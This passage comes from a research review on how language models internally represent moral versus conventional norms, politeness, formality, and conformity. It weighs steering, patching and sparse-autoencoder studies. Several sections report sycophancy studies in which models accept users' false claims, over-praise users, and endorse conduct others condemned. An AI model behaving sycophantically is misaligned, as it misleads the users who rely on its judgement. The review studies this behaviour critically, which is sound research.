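Yu and colleagues describe the comparison posts as non-moral in some places and as posts about social norms in others. If most of these posts were about neither morality nor convention, the result shows only that the directions detect moral talk. Directions built without reference to convention might have worked just as well.

### Why steering barely moved authority

The researchers then steered with each direction while the models answered a moral foundations questionnaire on a scale from 1 to 5. They averaged the five possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave each one, and measured how fast the score for the matching foundation rose with the steering strength. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the score rose per unit of steering by 0.239 points for care, 0.191 for fairness and 0.187 for sanctity, but only 0.081 for loyalty and 0.041 for authority.

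In the first version of their paper, Yu and colleagues attributed this to post-training. Following instructions resembles respect for authority, and being a helpful assistant resembles loyalty. If post-training leads the model to represent respect for authority and loyalty as part of ordinary social norms, subtracting social norms also removes most of the authority and loyalty directions, leaving little to steer with.

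They steered with the ten sparse autoencoder features closest to each foundation's direction, and all of the reported slopes rose. They took this as evidence that the missing signal was still there.

| Foundation | Slope with foundation direction | Slope with ten features | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.239 | 0.523 | 0.284 |
| Loyalty | 0.081 | 0.301 | 0.220 |
| Authority | 0.041 | 0.234 | 0.193 |

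The slope for authority grew almost sixfold, but mainly because it started near zero. Care gained the most in absolute terms, although this explanation implies that care had nothing to recover. Steering ten features together may also disturb the model more. In the latest version of the paper, feature steering lowered this model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by up to 3.5 percentage points, while steering with a foundation direction over the same range lowered it by at most 0.6. The features that Yu and colleagues matched to authority also include one for polite, expert-style explanations and one for mentions of assistants, and neither is clearly about respect for rank.

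The first version covered only two models, both post-trained, so it could not show that post-training was the cause. The latest version also covers base models, and its results weaken that explanation. In all 14 models, base and post-trained, directions that contrast loyalty with authority barely separated posts about one from posts about the other, with distances between 0.06 and 0.27 standard deviations. Post-training therefore did not create the overlap between loyalty and authority, though it may have increased it in some models. In the Llama and Mistral families, the post-trained models also generally separated moral posts from the comparison posts more clearly than the base models did. If post-training had merged moral foundations with social norms, it should have made that separation less clear.

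Ordinary text may already link authority with custom. In a further test, Yu and colleagues steered the models from authority towards care without using the social-norm scenarios, and gave them a separate questionnaire about values. Ratings for conformity fell in 10 of the 14 models and ratings for tradition fell in 11, including five of the seven base models in each case.

The low slope for authority could also result from the choice of layer. The researchers steered each foundation at the layer where it responded best. Activations grow larger in later layers, so a push of fixed size is smaller relative to them if a foundation's best layer comes late.

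### Three explanations for a "moral" component

Scenarios about cruelty and bad manners differ in topic, wording and severity as well as in the kind of norm. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, designed their comparison to remove as many of these differences as possible. They started with an incomplete sentence such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally", which a model might continue with "justified" or "wrong". A component that changes the answer could be responding to the moral content, to the request for a judgement by any norm, or to the word "morally".

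To tell these apart, the researchers wrote pairs of short phrases that differ by one to three tokens, with one phrase better than the other. In the moral pairs, one phrase is morally better. In four other kinds of pair, the better phrase is more prudent, more polite, better made or better reasoned. A last group describes things that are good or bad without judging anyone's conduct.

| Kind of pair | Example | Pairs kept |
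|---|---|---|
| Moral | Comforting or mocking a crying child | 80 |
| Prudential | Inspecting or forgetting the tent before a camping trip | 37 |
| Etiquette | Greeting or avoiding the host at a party | 22 |
| Aesthetic | Trimming or hacking a mansion's hedges | 24 |
| Epistemic | Verifying or trusting a surprising statistic | 24 |
| Descriptive | A harvest after steady rain or severe drought | 40 |

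Five annotators rated the pairs without knowing which kind each was meant to be, and the researchers kept a pair only if at least four of the five agreed with the intended answers. On a scale from 0 to 3, the annotators gave the moral pairs an average moral rating of 2.8 and the prudential, etiquette, aesthetic and epistemic pairs an average of 0.2. The non-moral pairs used the same sentence templates as the moral ones, in similar proportions, and both versions of every pair had the same number of tokens.

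Every phrase appeared in one prompt ending in "is morally" and in another ending in "is". Two opening sentences encouraged the models to answer with a good-or-bad word, one by calling a sunny day at the beach good and the other by calling a flat tyre bad. The score was the total probability of 14 approving words minus that of 14 disapproving ones. A model's preference on a pair was the difference between its scores for the two versions.

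Liga and colleagues ran the experiment on the base and post-trained versions of seven models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Before running any model on the new pairs, they fixed their hypotheses and how they would interpret each possible result.

### The heads that carry a verdict

An attention module has several heads, each of which selects its own information from earlier tokens. Liga and colleagues patched the heads one at a time, running the model on the worse version of a pair with one head's output copied from the better version. The change in the score is the head's effect. In each model, they used an earlier set of 73 moral pairs and 32 descriptive ones to pick the ten heads whose effects were most skewed towards the moral pairs.

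Raw effects turned out to be a poor guide. In the Llama model with 1 billion parameters, 442 of the 512 heads had significantly larger effects on the moral pairs than on the descriptive ones. Almost every head looked moral because the effects of all heads together were larger on those prompts. The researchers therefore divided each head's effect by the total for the pair:

$$\mathrm{share}_{ih} = \frac{|e_{ih}|}{\sum_{h'} |e_{ih'}|}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\text{mean share on moral pairs}}{\text{mean share on pairs judged by other norms}}$$

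where $e_{ih}$ is the effect of head $h$ on pair $i$, and $\rho$ adds up the shares of the ten chosen heads. Suppose, with invented numbers, that four heads have effects of 0.08, 0.04, 0.02 and 0.02 on a moral pair and exactly half as much on an etiquette pair. All four seem twice as important for morality. But the head with the largest effect has a share of 0.08/0.16, or 50%, on the moral pair and 0.04/0.08, also 50%, on the etiquette pair. It plays the same part in both judgements.

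On the new pairs, $\rho$ averaged 1.00 over the 14 models when the prompt ended in "is morally" (confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07) and 0.90 without the word "morally" (0.84 to 0.96). The heads chosen because they seemed to specialise in morality therefore contributed as much to verdicts on prudence, manners, taste and evidence as to moral verdicts, or slightly more. Comparing the moral pairs with each other kind of norm separately gave similar ratios, including for etiquette.

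The ratio varied more across individual models, from 0.83 to 1.22 with "morally" and from 0.70 to 1.08 without it. The lowest value came from one of the Qwen2.5-7B models. For many models the interval was too wide to rule out a 25% difference, so the evidence for equality comes mostly from the models taken together. When the researchers kept "morally" but dropped the two opening sentences, a small moral preference appeared, with a ratio of 1.12.

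The models also depend on these heads. When Liga and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with their average values, the models' preference for the better version shrank at least as much for the other norms as for morality.

| Prompt ending | Preference lost on moral pairs | Preference lost on pairs judged by other norms |
|---|---|---|
| "is morally" | 23% | 28% |
| "is" | 18% | 21% |

These are medians over the 14 models, and removing ten random heads caused a drop of about 1%. The effect was even larger on 400 sentences that other researchers had written for the ETHICS benchmark, where removing the ten heads eliminated 37–39% of the difference between acceptable and unacceptable conduct.

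The heads don't seem to be specific to norms either. Their share was about a fifth smaller on the descriptive pairs. To test whether this was because the heads specialise in judging conduct, the researchers wrote 58 more descriptive pairs in which something good or bad happens to a person, such as winning or losing a raffle. Without the word "morally", the heads had the same share on these pairs as on the pairs about norms. With it, their share was about halfway between their shares on the pairs about norms and the pairs about things. Losing a raffle doesn't break a norm, so the heads apparently help to evaluate anything good or bad that involves a person.

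Another test reduces the concern about how the heads were selected. The researchers chose ten heads using half of the new moral pairs and tested them on the other half, then did the same with the pairs about other norms. With "morally" in the prompt, neither set of heads favoured its own kind of pair by more than 4%. But removing the original ten heads left about three quarters of each preference intact, so more specialised components could exist elsewhere.

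A second limit is that the result depends on whether the model answers with a letter or an evaluative word. When the models had to choose between the two versions of a pair, labelled A and B, removing the heads eliminated a median of 24% of the preference on moral pairs, but this loss exceeded the loss from every random set of heads in only 6 of the 14 models. Gao and colleagues similarly found that steering on norm questions can shift which option letter a model chooses rather than its judgement.

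### Features that follow the word "morally"

Liga and colleagues also examined 14 sparse autoencoders trained on the activations of seven of the models. In an initial search, they found between 37 and 222 features in each autoencoder that separated moral prompts from neutral ones. Another researcher might well have labelled these features moral.

Most of these features respond to the last word of the prompt. A phrase about a good harvest, followed by "is morally", activated them 70–99% as strongly as a moral phrase did. A moral phrase without "morally" activated them at 1–33% of their usual level. "Ethically" activated them about four fifths as strongly as "morally", "socially" about half as strongly and "logically" about a third as strongly. Starting the sentence with "Morally speaking" had almost no effect, because the researchers measured the features at the end of the prompt.

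A search on the new pairs found features that respond more to content. With "morally" in the prompt, 12 of the 14 autoencoders had more features separating moral pairs from other norms than separating the other norms from one another, compared with only 3 without it. Similarly, features separated the etiquette pairs from the other non-moral norms in 5 of the 14 autoencoders when the prompt ended in "is socially", and in none when it ended in "is morally", "is logically" or plain "is". A convention may become distinct in the features when the question's wording emphasizes it. However, these autoencoders capture little of the difference between the two versions of a pair, so they could easily miss a feature for conventions that is always active.

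### How the models represent the kind of norm

The models can usually tell etiquette from morality, even though the two share heads. Liga and colleagues gave the models five examples, then asked them to complete phrases ending in "is a matter of". Among the words for the five standards, each model gave the highest probability to the one the annotators had chosen on 81–92% of prompts, compared with 20% for random guessing. A classifier also identified the standard from the output of the ten heads with 83% accuracy. It did equally well on ten random heads, which suggests that this information is widespread in the network.

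The kind of norm has a small effect on the verdict. In the eight models with up to 3 billion parameters, the researchers used a Jacobian lens, a method that estimates from a middle layer which words a model is on course to produce. With it, they found a direction for words such as "morality" without relying on their pairs. Removing this direction or swapping it for another standard's direction reduced the preference on moral pairs by 2–11% in seven of the eight models, and affected other pairs less or not at all.

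They also looked at neurons, the individual units inside the MLPs. Using half of the pairs, they selected the 25 neurons in each layer that differed most between moral pairs and other norms. They then tested the effect of removing these neurons on the other half. In four Llama models, the effect was specific to morality when the prompt did not contain "morally".

| Model | Change in preference on moral pairs | Change on pairs judged by other norms |
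|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −9% | −1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −8% | −2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −5% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −9% | +1% |

Even these neurons may not represent morality as such. The researchers wrote 23 matched sets in which the same act harms either someone else or only the person doing it, such as driving off without fastening your child's seat belt or your own. Removing the neurons weakened both judgements by about the same amount, so the neurons seem to respond more to the type of harm than to its moral status. However, a classifier trained on the original pairs picked out the moral case from the activations 90% of the time, so the activations did contain the distinction.

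The same study suggests another interpretation of the steering by Yu and colleagues. Liga and colleagues computed one direction from worse to better conduct using moral pairs and another using the other norms, and the cosines between the two ranged from 0.72 to 0.94. Adding the second direction made the models evaluate every kind of phrase more favourably, including moral ones. Adding a direction that runs from the other norms towards morality made the models more likely to call something a moral matter, but lowered their evaluations of every kind of phrase. Yu and colleagues computed their directions with a similar subtraction, so their steering may change what kind of matter a text seems to concern more than it changes approval or disapproval.

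Turiel's distinction could still hold inside these models. His tests concern what makes an act wrong, and a single mechanism that evaluates acts could respond correctly to permission if other parts of the network supplied that information. Neither group varied who allowed the act or where it took place. An experiment could add "the teacher allows it" to sentences about hitting and about pyjamas, and measure the projection onto the shared direction. If a model treats conventions as Turiel describes, permission should remove the disapproval of the pyjamas but barely change the disapproval of the hitting.

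### Before and after post-training

The shared mechanism is already present in base models. Liga and colleagues averaged each head's share over the new moral pairs, and these averages correlated at 0.88 to 0.96 between the base and post-trained versions of six of the seven models, and at 0.78 for the seventh, Qwen2.5-7B. Post-training changed the size of the effects more than their distribution. On the earlier moral pairs, for instance, the heads' total effect was 48% smaller in the post-trained version of Llama-3.2-1B.

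As with the moral foundations, this result is consistent with the feature and combined accounts, but it does not show that different characters share the mechanism. The post-trained models completed plain sentences without their usual chat format, so it is unclear whether they were speaking as the Assistant. The researchers also did not ask any model to play another character.

The results suggest what to look for in a future test. A character who only reversed the shared evaluation would approve of both cruelty and bad manners. A kind but rude character, who comforts the crying child but ignores the host, would need a computation that also uses whether the norm is moral or conventional. The models represent that information, but in these experiments it changed their verdicts by only a few per cent.

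## Politeness, praise and agreement

Politeness depends on wording as well as on acts such as greeting a host. An assistant has to choose how to phrase a request, a correction or a refusal in almost every conversation. Researchers have done little work on how models represent politeness as a whole. They have done more on praise and agreement, which polite people use in moderation.

### Politeness as care for face

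Most of this research uses the theory in Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson's *Politeness* (1987). It starts from the sociologist Erving Goffman's notion of face, the self-image that a person tries to maintain in front of others. Positive face is the wish for approval, and negative face is the wish to act without imposition. Many ordinary acts threaten face. Criticism, for example, threatens positive face, and a request threatens negative face. *Does Machine "know" interpersonal pragmatics?* (2026) summarises the theory as giving a speaker four options: speaking bluntly, using positive politeness (approval, common ground), using negative politeness (hedges, apologies, deference), or merely hinting or staying silent.

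The choice depends on how threatening the act is, which Brown and Levinson write as a sum:

$$W = D + P + R$$

$D$ is the social distance between the speaker and the hearer, $P$ is the hearer's power over the speaker, and $R$ is the size of the imposition. The formula is schematic because these quantities have no established units. In the invented examples below, someone asks for comments on a piece of writing, and each row after the first increases one of these quantities.

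| Change | Situation | Likely wording |
|---|---|---|
| None | A friend, one page | "Have a look at this page for me." |
| More distance | A colleague you have never met, one page | "Hello, we haven't met. Could you look at this page?" |
| More power | A boss you know well, one page | "Could you possibly look at this page when you have a moment?" |
| More imposition | A friend, a whole thesis by Monday | "I'm so sorry to ask, and please say no, but could you read my thesis by Monday?" |

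Groups differ in how their wording reflects a relationship. *Cooking Up Politeness in Human-AI Information Seeking Dialogue* (2026) cites a finding that British students show deference in emails to lecturers, while Australian students write to them as equals.

If politeness is a norm of this kind, a model that keeps producing polite words has a polite style, but it follows the norm only if it takes account of who is speaking to whom.

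### Steering GPT-2 towards politeness

In *From Black Box to Controller*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) steered politeness directly with a method they call NeuroSteer. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the layer 6 activations of GPT-2 small, a base model from 2019 with 117 million parameters. They also divided about 10,900 texts labelled for politeness three to one between training and testing.

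To choose features, the researchers counted how often each one was active:

$$\Delta_j = \text{share of tokens in polite texts with feature } j \text{ active} - \text{share in impolite texts}$$

The researchers kept the features with the largest differences. While the model wrote, they added each feature to its activations at its usual strength multiplied by a coefficient $\alpha$. The model received the opening of a polite or impolite text and continued it, and another language model judged the continuation. For comparison, they also trained GPT-2 on the task, both by updating all its weights and with LoRA, which takes less compute because it trains only a small set of added weights.

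| Method | Polite openings continued impolitely | Impolite openings continued politely | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 5.0% | not reported |
| Steering, α = 0.1 | 23.4% | 10.3% | 15.4 |
| Steering, α = 0.3 | 52.4% | 26.6% | 34.8 |
| Full fine-tuning | 8.1% | 19.4% | 15.9 |
| LoRA | 6.6% | 18.3% | 8.3 |

Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, so fluent writing usually has a low score. Tripling the steering strength more than doubled perplexity and both success rates. At the lower strength, steering made impolite texts polite less often than either kind of training did.

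Steering produced rudeness more easily than politeness. This also holds in log-odds, which the stronger setting shifted by about 3.1 towards rudeness and 1.9 towards politeness. Rudeness may be easier to produce because one insult makes a whole text rude, even if it also contains a "please". When Chen and colleagues used the same method to make text more negative, the model at the strongest setting continued "I want to know" with little more than a string of abusive words. The politeness features may also work mainly by adding certain words. The researchers did not report a test with randomly chosen features, which would show how much of the change comes from disturbing the model at all.

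The experiment shows that a small base model has features that influence how polite its text sounds, so a model can have such features without the training that creates the Assistant. The experiment did not vary the relationship between writer and reader.

### Formality across languages

Few other studies look for politeness inside a network. *Interpreting Neural Networks to Improve Politeness Comprehension* (2016), an early example, examines a small network trained to score the politeness of requests. The researchers grouped the network's activations and found that indefinite pronouns and punctuation were cues that earlier lists had missed. But the network learned from politeness labels, so the result is better evidence about polite requests than about what a language model learns by predicting text.

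The evidence on formality is better. In *A Universal Vibe?*, Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026) studied slang in Gemma-2-9B-IT, a post-trained model from Google. They used words with both a literal and a slang meaning, such as "fire" in "a big fire in London" and "that movie was straight fire", so that a feature that responded only to the word itself would not distinguish the two uses. For English, Hebrew and Russian separately, they ranked sparse autoencoder features by how much more often the features were active on the slang uses than on the literal ones. Ten features at layer 20 were among the top 100 in all three languages. When they shuffled the labels 10,000 times, the average number of shared features was below one and the largest was seven.

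Steering with these ten features changed formality in all three languages and in six others, including Japanese, Thai and Amharic, that the researchers had not used to choose the features. In those six, the average formality score fell from 0.55 at the most formal setting to 0.25 at the most informal, on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4o-mini gave the scores, which correlated at 0.62 with human ratings in the four languages the researchers checked.

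The features may not represent formality alone. Slang such as "fire" and "sick" usually expresses enthusiasm, and Kialy and colleagues acknowledge that the two uses of a word can differ in meaning and emotion as well as register. The steering result does not single out these features either. According to *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers can add components at right angles to a steering direction without detectably changing its effect, so many different directions would pass the same test. Formality also differs from politeness, since a lawyer's letter can be both formal and insulting.

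### Three kinds of pleasing answer

The most careful experiments concern sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users too much. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) asked whether agreement and praise come from the same mechanism. They defined three behaviours using the user's claim $c$, the model's answer $y$ and the correct answer $y^*$.

| Behaviour | Definition | Example |
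|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement | $y = c$, but $c \neq y^*$ | The user believes 18 − 12 is 5, and the model says 5 |
| Genuine agreement | $y = c = y^*$ | The user believes it is 6, and the model says 6 |
| Sycophantic praise | Exaggerated praise of the user, whatever the answer | The model calls the user brilliant |

A model may repeat a user's error because it cannot answer the question correctly, so the researchers kept only questions that the model answered correctly when the user expressed no opinion. The correct answer had to be at least 2.7 times as probable as any alternative and appear in at least 80% of 50 samples. Praise has no correct answer to compare it with, so the researchers introduced the user as a mathematics professor, for whom compliments on simple subtraction would be excessive.

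One study built nine datasets from arithmetic and simple facts, and computed difference-in-means directions for genuine agreement, sycophantic agreement and praise at the last token of the model's response. Most of the work used Qwen3-30B-Instruct. In layers 2 to 10, the directions for genuine and sycophantic agreement were almost identical, with a cosine of about 0.99. The cosine fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat from layer 30. The direction for praise had a cosine below 0.2 with both throughout. Four other models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

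The researchers then steered three models along each direction. The table shows the average percentage-point change in the targeted behaviour, with the largest change in either of the other two behaviours in brackets.

| Behaviour steered | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 (1.0) | 10.4 (1.5) | 7.1 (0.6) |
| Genuine agreement | 8.7 (0.4) | 4.1 (0.2) | 7.6 (2.2) |
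| Sycophantic praise | 9.3 (0.4) | 3.9 (0.0) | 38.8 (7.9) |

These are averages over all layers, including early ones where steering did little. After the researchers removed the directions for the other two behaviours, steering still mainly affected the behaviour it targeted.

The effects were smaller on harder material. On 2,451 questions that invite common misconceptions, Qwen3-30B accepted the user's false claim 49.8% of the time. Strong steering moved this to 52.7% or 45.3%, depending on its sign, while genuine agreement changed by at most 0.2 points. In multi-turn conversations, steering towards sycophantic agreement made the model give in about a quarter of a turn earlier, while steering towards genuine agreement made almost no difference. But the two kinds of steering had similar effects on how often the model reversed its position.

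### Is there still a shared agreement feature?

The results are evidence against a single "be agreeable" feature that controls all three behaviours, since steering along it would make the model accept true claims, accept false claims and pay compliments more often. A developer who trains a model to stop flattering people therefore can't assume that it will also stop accepting their false claims.

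But the model could still use a shared feature for agreement and combine it with one for truth. Suppose a layer has one number for whether the answer agrees with the user, 1 or −1, and another for whether the answer is true, $s$ or $-s$. Genuine agreement is then at $(1, s)$, sycophantic agreement at $(1, -s)$, and the two kinds of disagreement at $(-1, s)$ and $(-1, -s)$. If all four are equally common, subtracting the average of the other three from each kind of agreement gives directions proportional to $(1, s)$ and $(1, -s)$. The cosine between them is

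$$\frac{1 - s^2}{1 + s^2}$$

The cosine falls from 0.99 at $s$ = 0.07 to 0.07 at $s$ = 0.93. The divergence that Vennemeyer and colleagues found could therefore occur if the agreement feature stayed the same and the model represented truth more strongly in later layers.

This arrangement could also explain the selective steering. Adding $(1, -s)$ pushes the model towards agreement and away from truth. Both pushes favour repeating the error when the user is wrong, but they oppose each other when the user is right, so genuine agreement may hardly change. Steering along the sum of the two directions, which is proportional to $(1, 0)$, would test this explanation. If the directions share a feature, this should increase agreement with both true and false claims, even in later layers.

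This objection does not apply to the separation of praise from agreement, but the evidence for that separation is narrow. The researchers computed the praise direction after the model had processed the whole response, including the compliments, so the direction may partly represent complimentary words. They measured the effect of steering by having the model complete a sentence beginning "you are" and classifying the adjective. The results show that steering can change the compliment without changing the model's answers to factual questions, but not that steering would make the model flatter users more in ordinary conversation.

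Vennemeyer and colleagues show that linear directions can separate the behaviours, but they leave open whether the model also links them in a nonlinear way. They tested only post-trained models, so the study can't show whether the separation existed before post-training.

### How models' politeness differs from people's

Zhao and Hawkins (2025), in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, gave people and models the same task. A character had privately rated someone's performance from 0 to 3 hearts and had to comment on it, aiming to be informative, kind or both. When the replies were multiple choice, large models often made the same choices as people, such as calling a poor performance "not terrible" when the character aimed to be both informative and kind.

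Base models did this nearly as well as post-trained ones. The correlation with people's choices was 0.65 for the base version of Qwen2.5-72B and 0.66 for the post-trained version. For Llama-3.1-70B, the correlations were 0.66 and 0.73. Much of this skill therefore comes from learning to predict text. However, the prompts described the speaker and the speaker's aim, so a model could succeed by predicting what that character would say. This means the result fits the persona account as well as it fits the other two.

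In a second experiment, 156 people and three models wrote their own comments. Evaluators preferred the models' comments 66% of the time. People hedged less when the performance was good, but the models still used a good deal of hedging and indirectness. Brown and Levinson's theory would predict the human pattern, since praise for a good performance poses little threat to the performer's face.

In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) used the same theory to define social sycophancy as excessively preserving the user's face. They compared eight models' answers with people's answers to 3,027 requests for personal advice.

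| Behaviour | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Reassuring the user emotionally | 76% | 22% |
| Using indirect language | 87% | 20% |
| Accepting the way the user framed the problem | 90% | 60% |

When given posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, the models approved of the poster's conduct in 42% of the cases where the forum had condemned it. This is the strongest evidence that the models are too agreeable, because it concerns their judgement as well as their tone. Reassurance is harder to call a fault, and the verdicts of strangers on a forum may be a poor standard for an assistant.

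Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) object in *FIGS* that such measures penalise ordinary empathy. In 500 simulated conversations, they scored yielding to the user separately from acknowledging the user's feelings. The eight models tended to yield under sustained pressure, and an instruction to put accuracy first made them cold. So a prompt can change firmness and warmth together, even if the model represents them separately.

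### A norm or only a style

In a later study, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, tested whether models adjust their praise to the person receiving it. A five-year-old who solves a simple sum deserves more praise than an engineer who does the same. The researchers modelled the praise that a contribution warrants as

$$W = a \cdot \sigma\big(b_0 + b_1 (V - E)\big)$$

where $V$ is the quality of the contribution, $E$ is the quality one would expect from that person, and $\sigma$ again squeezes numbers into the range from 0 to 1. They estimated $a$, $b_0$ and $b_1$ from their own judgements of which responses praised too much.

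The models adjusted their praise only weakly. On mathematics, chemistry and economics questions, GPT-5.4 praised between 55% and 60% of users at every level of expected ability. Claude Sonnet 4.6 adjusted more, praising 68% of the users expected to be least able and about 51% of those expected to be most able. When the researchers sorted conversations into ten groups by how much praise they warranted, the average warranted amount rose about 200-fold from the lowest group to the highest, while GPT-5.4's praise rose about fourfold. The 200-fold figure depends heavily on the fitted formula, but the models were clearly less sensitive than the annotators.

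Experiments on politeness directions usually can't distinguish the two, because they leave out the addressee. In *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026), for example, the judge scores steered requests on how polite they would sound to "a typical recipient", using cues such as thanks, apologies and hedges. Language models handle such cues well. The experts who checked a model's explanations for *T-FIX* (2025) trusted it on "please" and "thank you" but trusted it less when politeness depended on context.

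Difference-in-means directions have a further problem. Suppose a model represents both how deferential a text is and how well its wording suits the addressee, and gives suitability these values:

| Wording | To a close friend | To a new boss |
|---|---|---|
| Casual | +1 | −1 |
| Deferential | −1 | +1 |

If both addressees are equally common, the average suitability is 0 for both casual and deferential texts. Subtracting one average from the other therefore removes suitability and leaves only the style. To find the norm, a researcher would have to contrast the two suitable combinations of style and addressee with the two unsuitable ones, so that style cancels out instead.

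A study of Japanese comes closer to testing the norm. Japanese speakers choose verb forms based on who they are talking to and who they are talking about. In *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models*, Braun (2026) wrote 56 pairs of scenarios that call for different levels of honorific language and gave them to TinySwallow-1.5B, a small Japanese model. A linear probe on the last token of the prompt identified the appropriate level with 96% accuracy at layer 15 of 28, compared with 64% for a random direction. The model therefore has information about which level the relationship calls for before it has written any polite wording that a probe could detect.

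The probe may still have relied on words in the scenarios, such as a job title. A similar probe for indirect refusals was 95% accurate, which Braun attributes partly to surface differences between the prompts. The evidence on the model's behaviour is also unclear. Braun reports that the model's preferred verb form changed with the scenario in 93% of the pairs, but that it preferred the correct form in only 55% of one kind of scenario and 34% of the other. If it had switched correctly in 93% of the pairs, both accuracies would have been at least 93%, so either many switches went the wrong way or some of the figures are wrong.

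Braun proposes activation patching as a next step. If the model uses the information that the probe detects, copying the activation from a scenario with a senior manager into one with a friend should make the model address the friend with honorifics.

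## Acceptance by a group

Politeness mostly concerns how one person treats another, but a group can reject even a polite person who votes against everyone else. Someone who votes with the group may want to stay welcome, or may think the others know better. Both motives lead to the same vote, but only the first is a response to approval and disapproval.

### Two reasons to agree

In 1955, the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished two motives for conformity. Normative conformity means agreeing with others to gain acceptance or avoid rejection, like laughing at a joke one didn't understand. Informational conformity means agreeing because others' choices are evidence of what is correct, like following a crowd to the exit of an unfamiliar station. Normative conformity should increase when others can see the choice, when they will judge it afterwards, and when the relationship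 will continue. Informational conformity should depend on what the others know.

In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, participants compared the lengths of lines after seven to nine actors had given the same wrong answer. Participants went along with the actors about 32% of the time. This fell to about 5.5% when one actor gave the right answer. The right answer was obvious, so psychologists usually attribute the errors to social pressure.

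Language models also conform to groups. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that all six frontier models tested did so, and that conformity grew with the number of other participants, up to five. But the paper says that social pressure has no meaningful counterpart in a language model. If so, all conformity in models is either informational or something simpler.

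### The banana-or-apple vote

In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) tested for normative conformity with a question that had no correct answer. They told a model it was one of 20 people at a meeting, voting on whether to display a banana or an apple in a room. The prompt gave the model a private preference for one fruit and said that everyone the model had asked preferred the other. They ran each version of the prompt 120 times, counted how often the model voted against its own preference, and averaged the results across prompts in which it preferred the banana and prompts in which it preferred the apple.

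They then changed one sentence at a time.

| Sentence compared with its opposite | Models that conformed more, out of six |
|---|---|
| Everyone will see how you voted | 4 |
| The vote will count in your performance review | 5 |
| You will keep working with these people | 4 |
| The others have seen the room and noted its colours and lighting | 5 |

The first three sentences concern acceptance and the last concerns information. None of them affected Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-5.1 hardly reacted to a public vote but reacted strongly to the performance review. Llama-3.1-70B already conformed every time the vote was public, so its increase in the review comparison must come from conforming less when the prompt said the vote would not count.

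The comparison between public and secret votes is well designed, because the others' opinions are equally good evidence in both. It is less clear why the models conformed. The prompt gave the model a name, colleagues and, in one version, an employer who reviews its performance. A model could conform because it predicts that such an employee would, which is the persona account, but the result also fits the feature account. Researchers could test between the two by repeating the vote with a character who enjoys being the only one to disagree.

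Bito and colleagues also added a fictional record of past meetings in which the others had backed one speaker. Four of the six models then agreed with that speaker more often. When a new speaker wore the same colour shirt as the influential one, agreement rose in three models and fell in one, while the other two never conformed. The effect of status therefore seems fairly common, but the evidence that it spreads to speakers who share an irrelevant attribute is weak.

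### Whether the activations reveal a motive

Bito and colleagues next asked whether the two kinds of conformity look different inside Llama-3.1-70B. At each layer $\ell$, they computed two difference vectors:

$$\Delta_\ell^{\text{norm}} = h_\ell(\text{public}) - h_\ell(\text{secret}), \qquad \Delta_\ell^{\text{info}} = h_\ell(\text{informed}) - h_\ell(\text{uninformed})$$

Here "informed" means that the others have seen the room. Up to about layer 25, the two vectors had a negative cosine, so they pointed in different directions. From about layer 30, each vector kept a fairly stable direction, and in the last five layers the two quickly became more similar. The researchers suggest that the two kinds of conformity may have distinct mechanisms that converge when the model prepares its output.

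However, the prompts in each pair differ by a sentence. One pair of sentences is about ballots and the other is about wall colours and lighting. A model that represented the meaning of these sentences would produce different vectors even if it had nothing like a motive.

A low cosine doesn't rule out a shared mechanism either. Suppose both vectors contain the same push towards agreement, with length 1, and each also contains a part of length $s$ that reflects its own sentence. If these parts are all at right angles, the cosine between the vectors is

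$$\frac{1}{1+s^2}$$

With $s$ = 3, the cosine is only 0.1, although the push towards agreement is the same. The cosine would be negative only if the sentences opposed each other in some respect, but that opposition could also come from their content.

The position of the measurement is another problem. The researchers took the activations just before the first token of the answer, which was an opening bracket in every condition because the prompt required a fixed format with the name of the fruit last. The model may already have selected a fruit by then, but the similarity in the last five layers could easily come from the format of the answer.

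The study's other prompts would allow a better test. If the model represents a wish for acceptance, the vectors for a public vote, a performance review and a continuing relationship should resemble one another more than they resemble the informational vector, despite their different topics. Adding the component these three vectors share to the model's activations on the secret-ballot prompt should also increase conformity, without making the model more inclined to trust people who have seen the room. Bito and colleagues did no steering, and they describe their analysis as ongoing.

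### Conformity without a speaker

Much of what researchers measure as conformity may not be social. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, point out that a typical test both introduces other speakers and repeats a wrong answer. They tested the effects of these separately in six open-weight models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, using seven sets of questions. After a model answered, they inserted six lines asserting the wrong option it had found most plausible, then asked again. The table shows how often the models abandoned a correct answer.

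| Text inserted before the second answer | Correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% |
| The wrong answer, with no speaker | 66.5% |
| The wrong answer from numbered people | 57.4% |
| The wrong answer from named, chatty peers | 66.8% |
| The wrong answer from a panel of experts | 79.4% |

Adding ordinary speakers did not increase the effect, and experts added only 12.9 percentage points. In two of the models, a single unattributed line changed 91.6% of correct answers, while one named speaker changed 51.3%.

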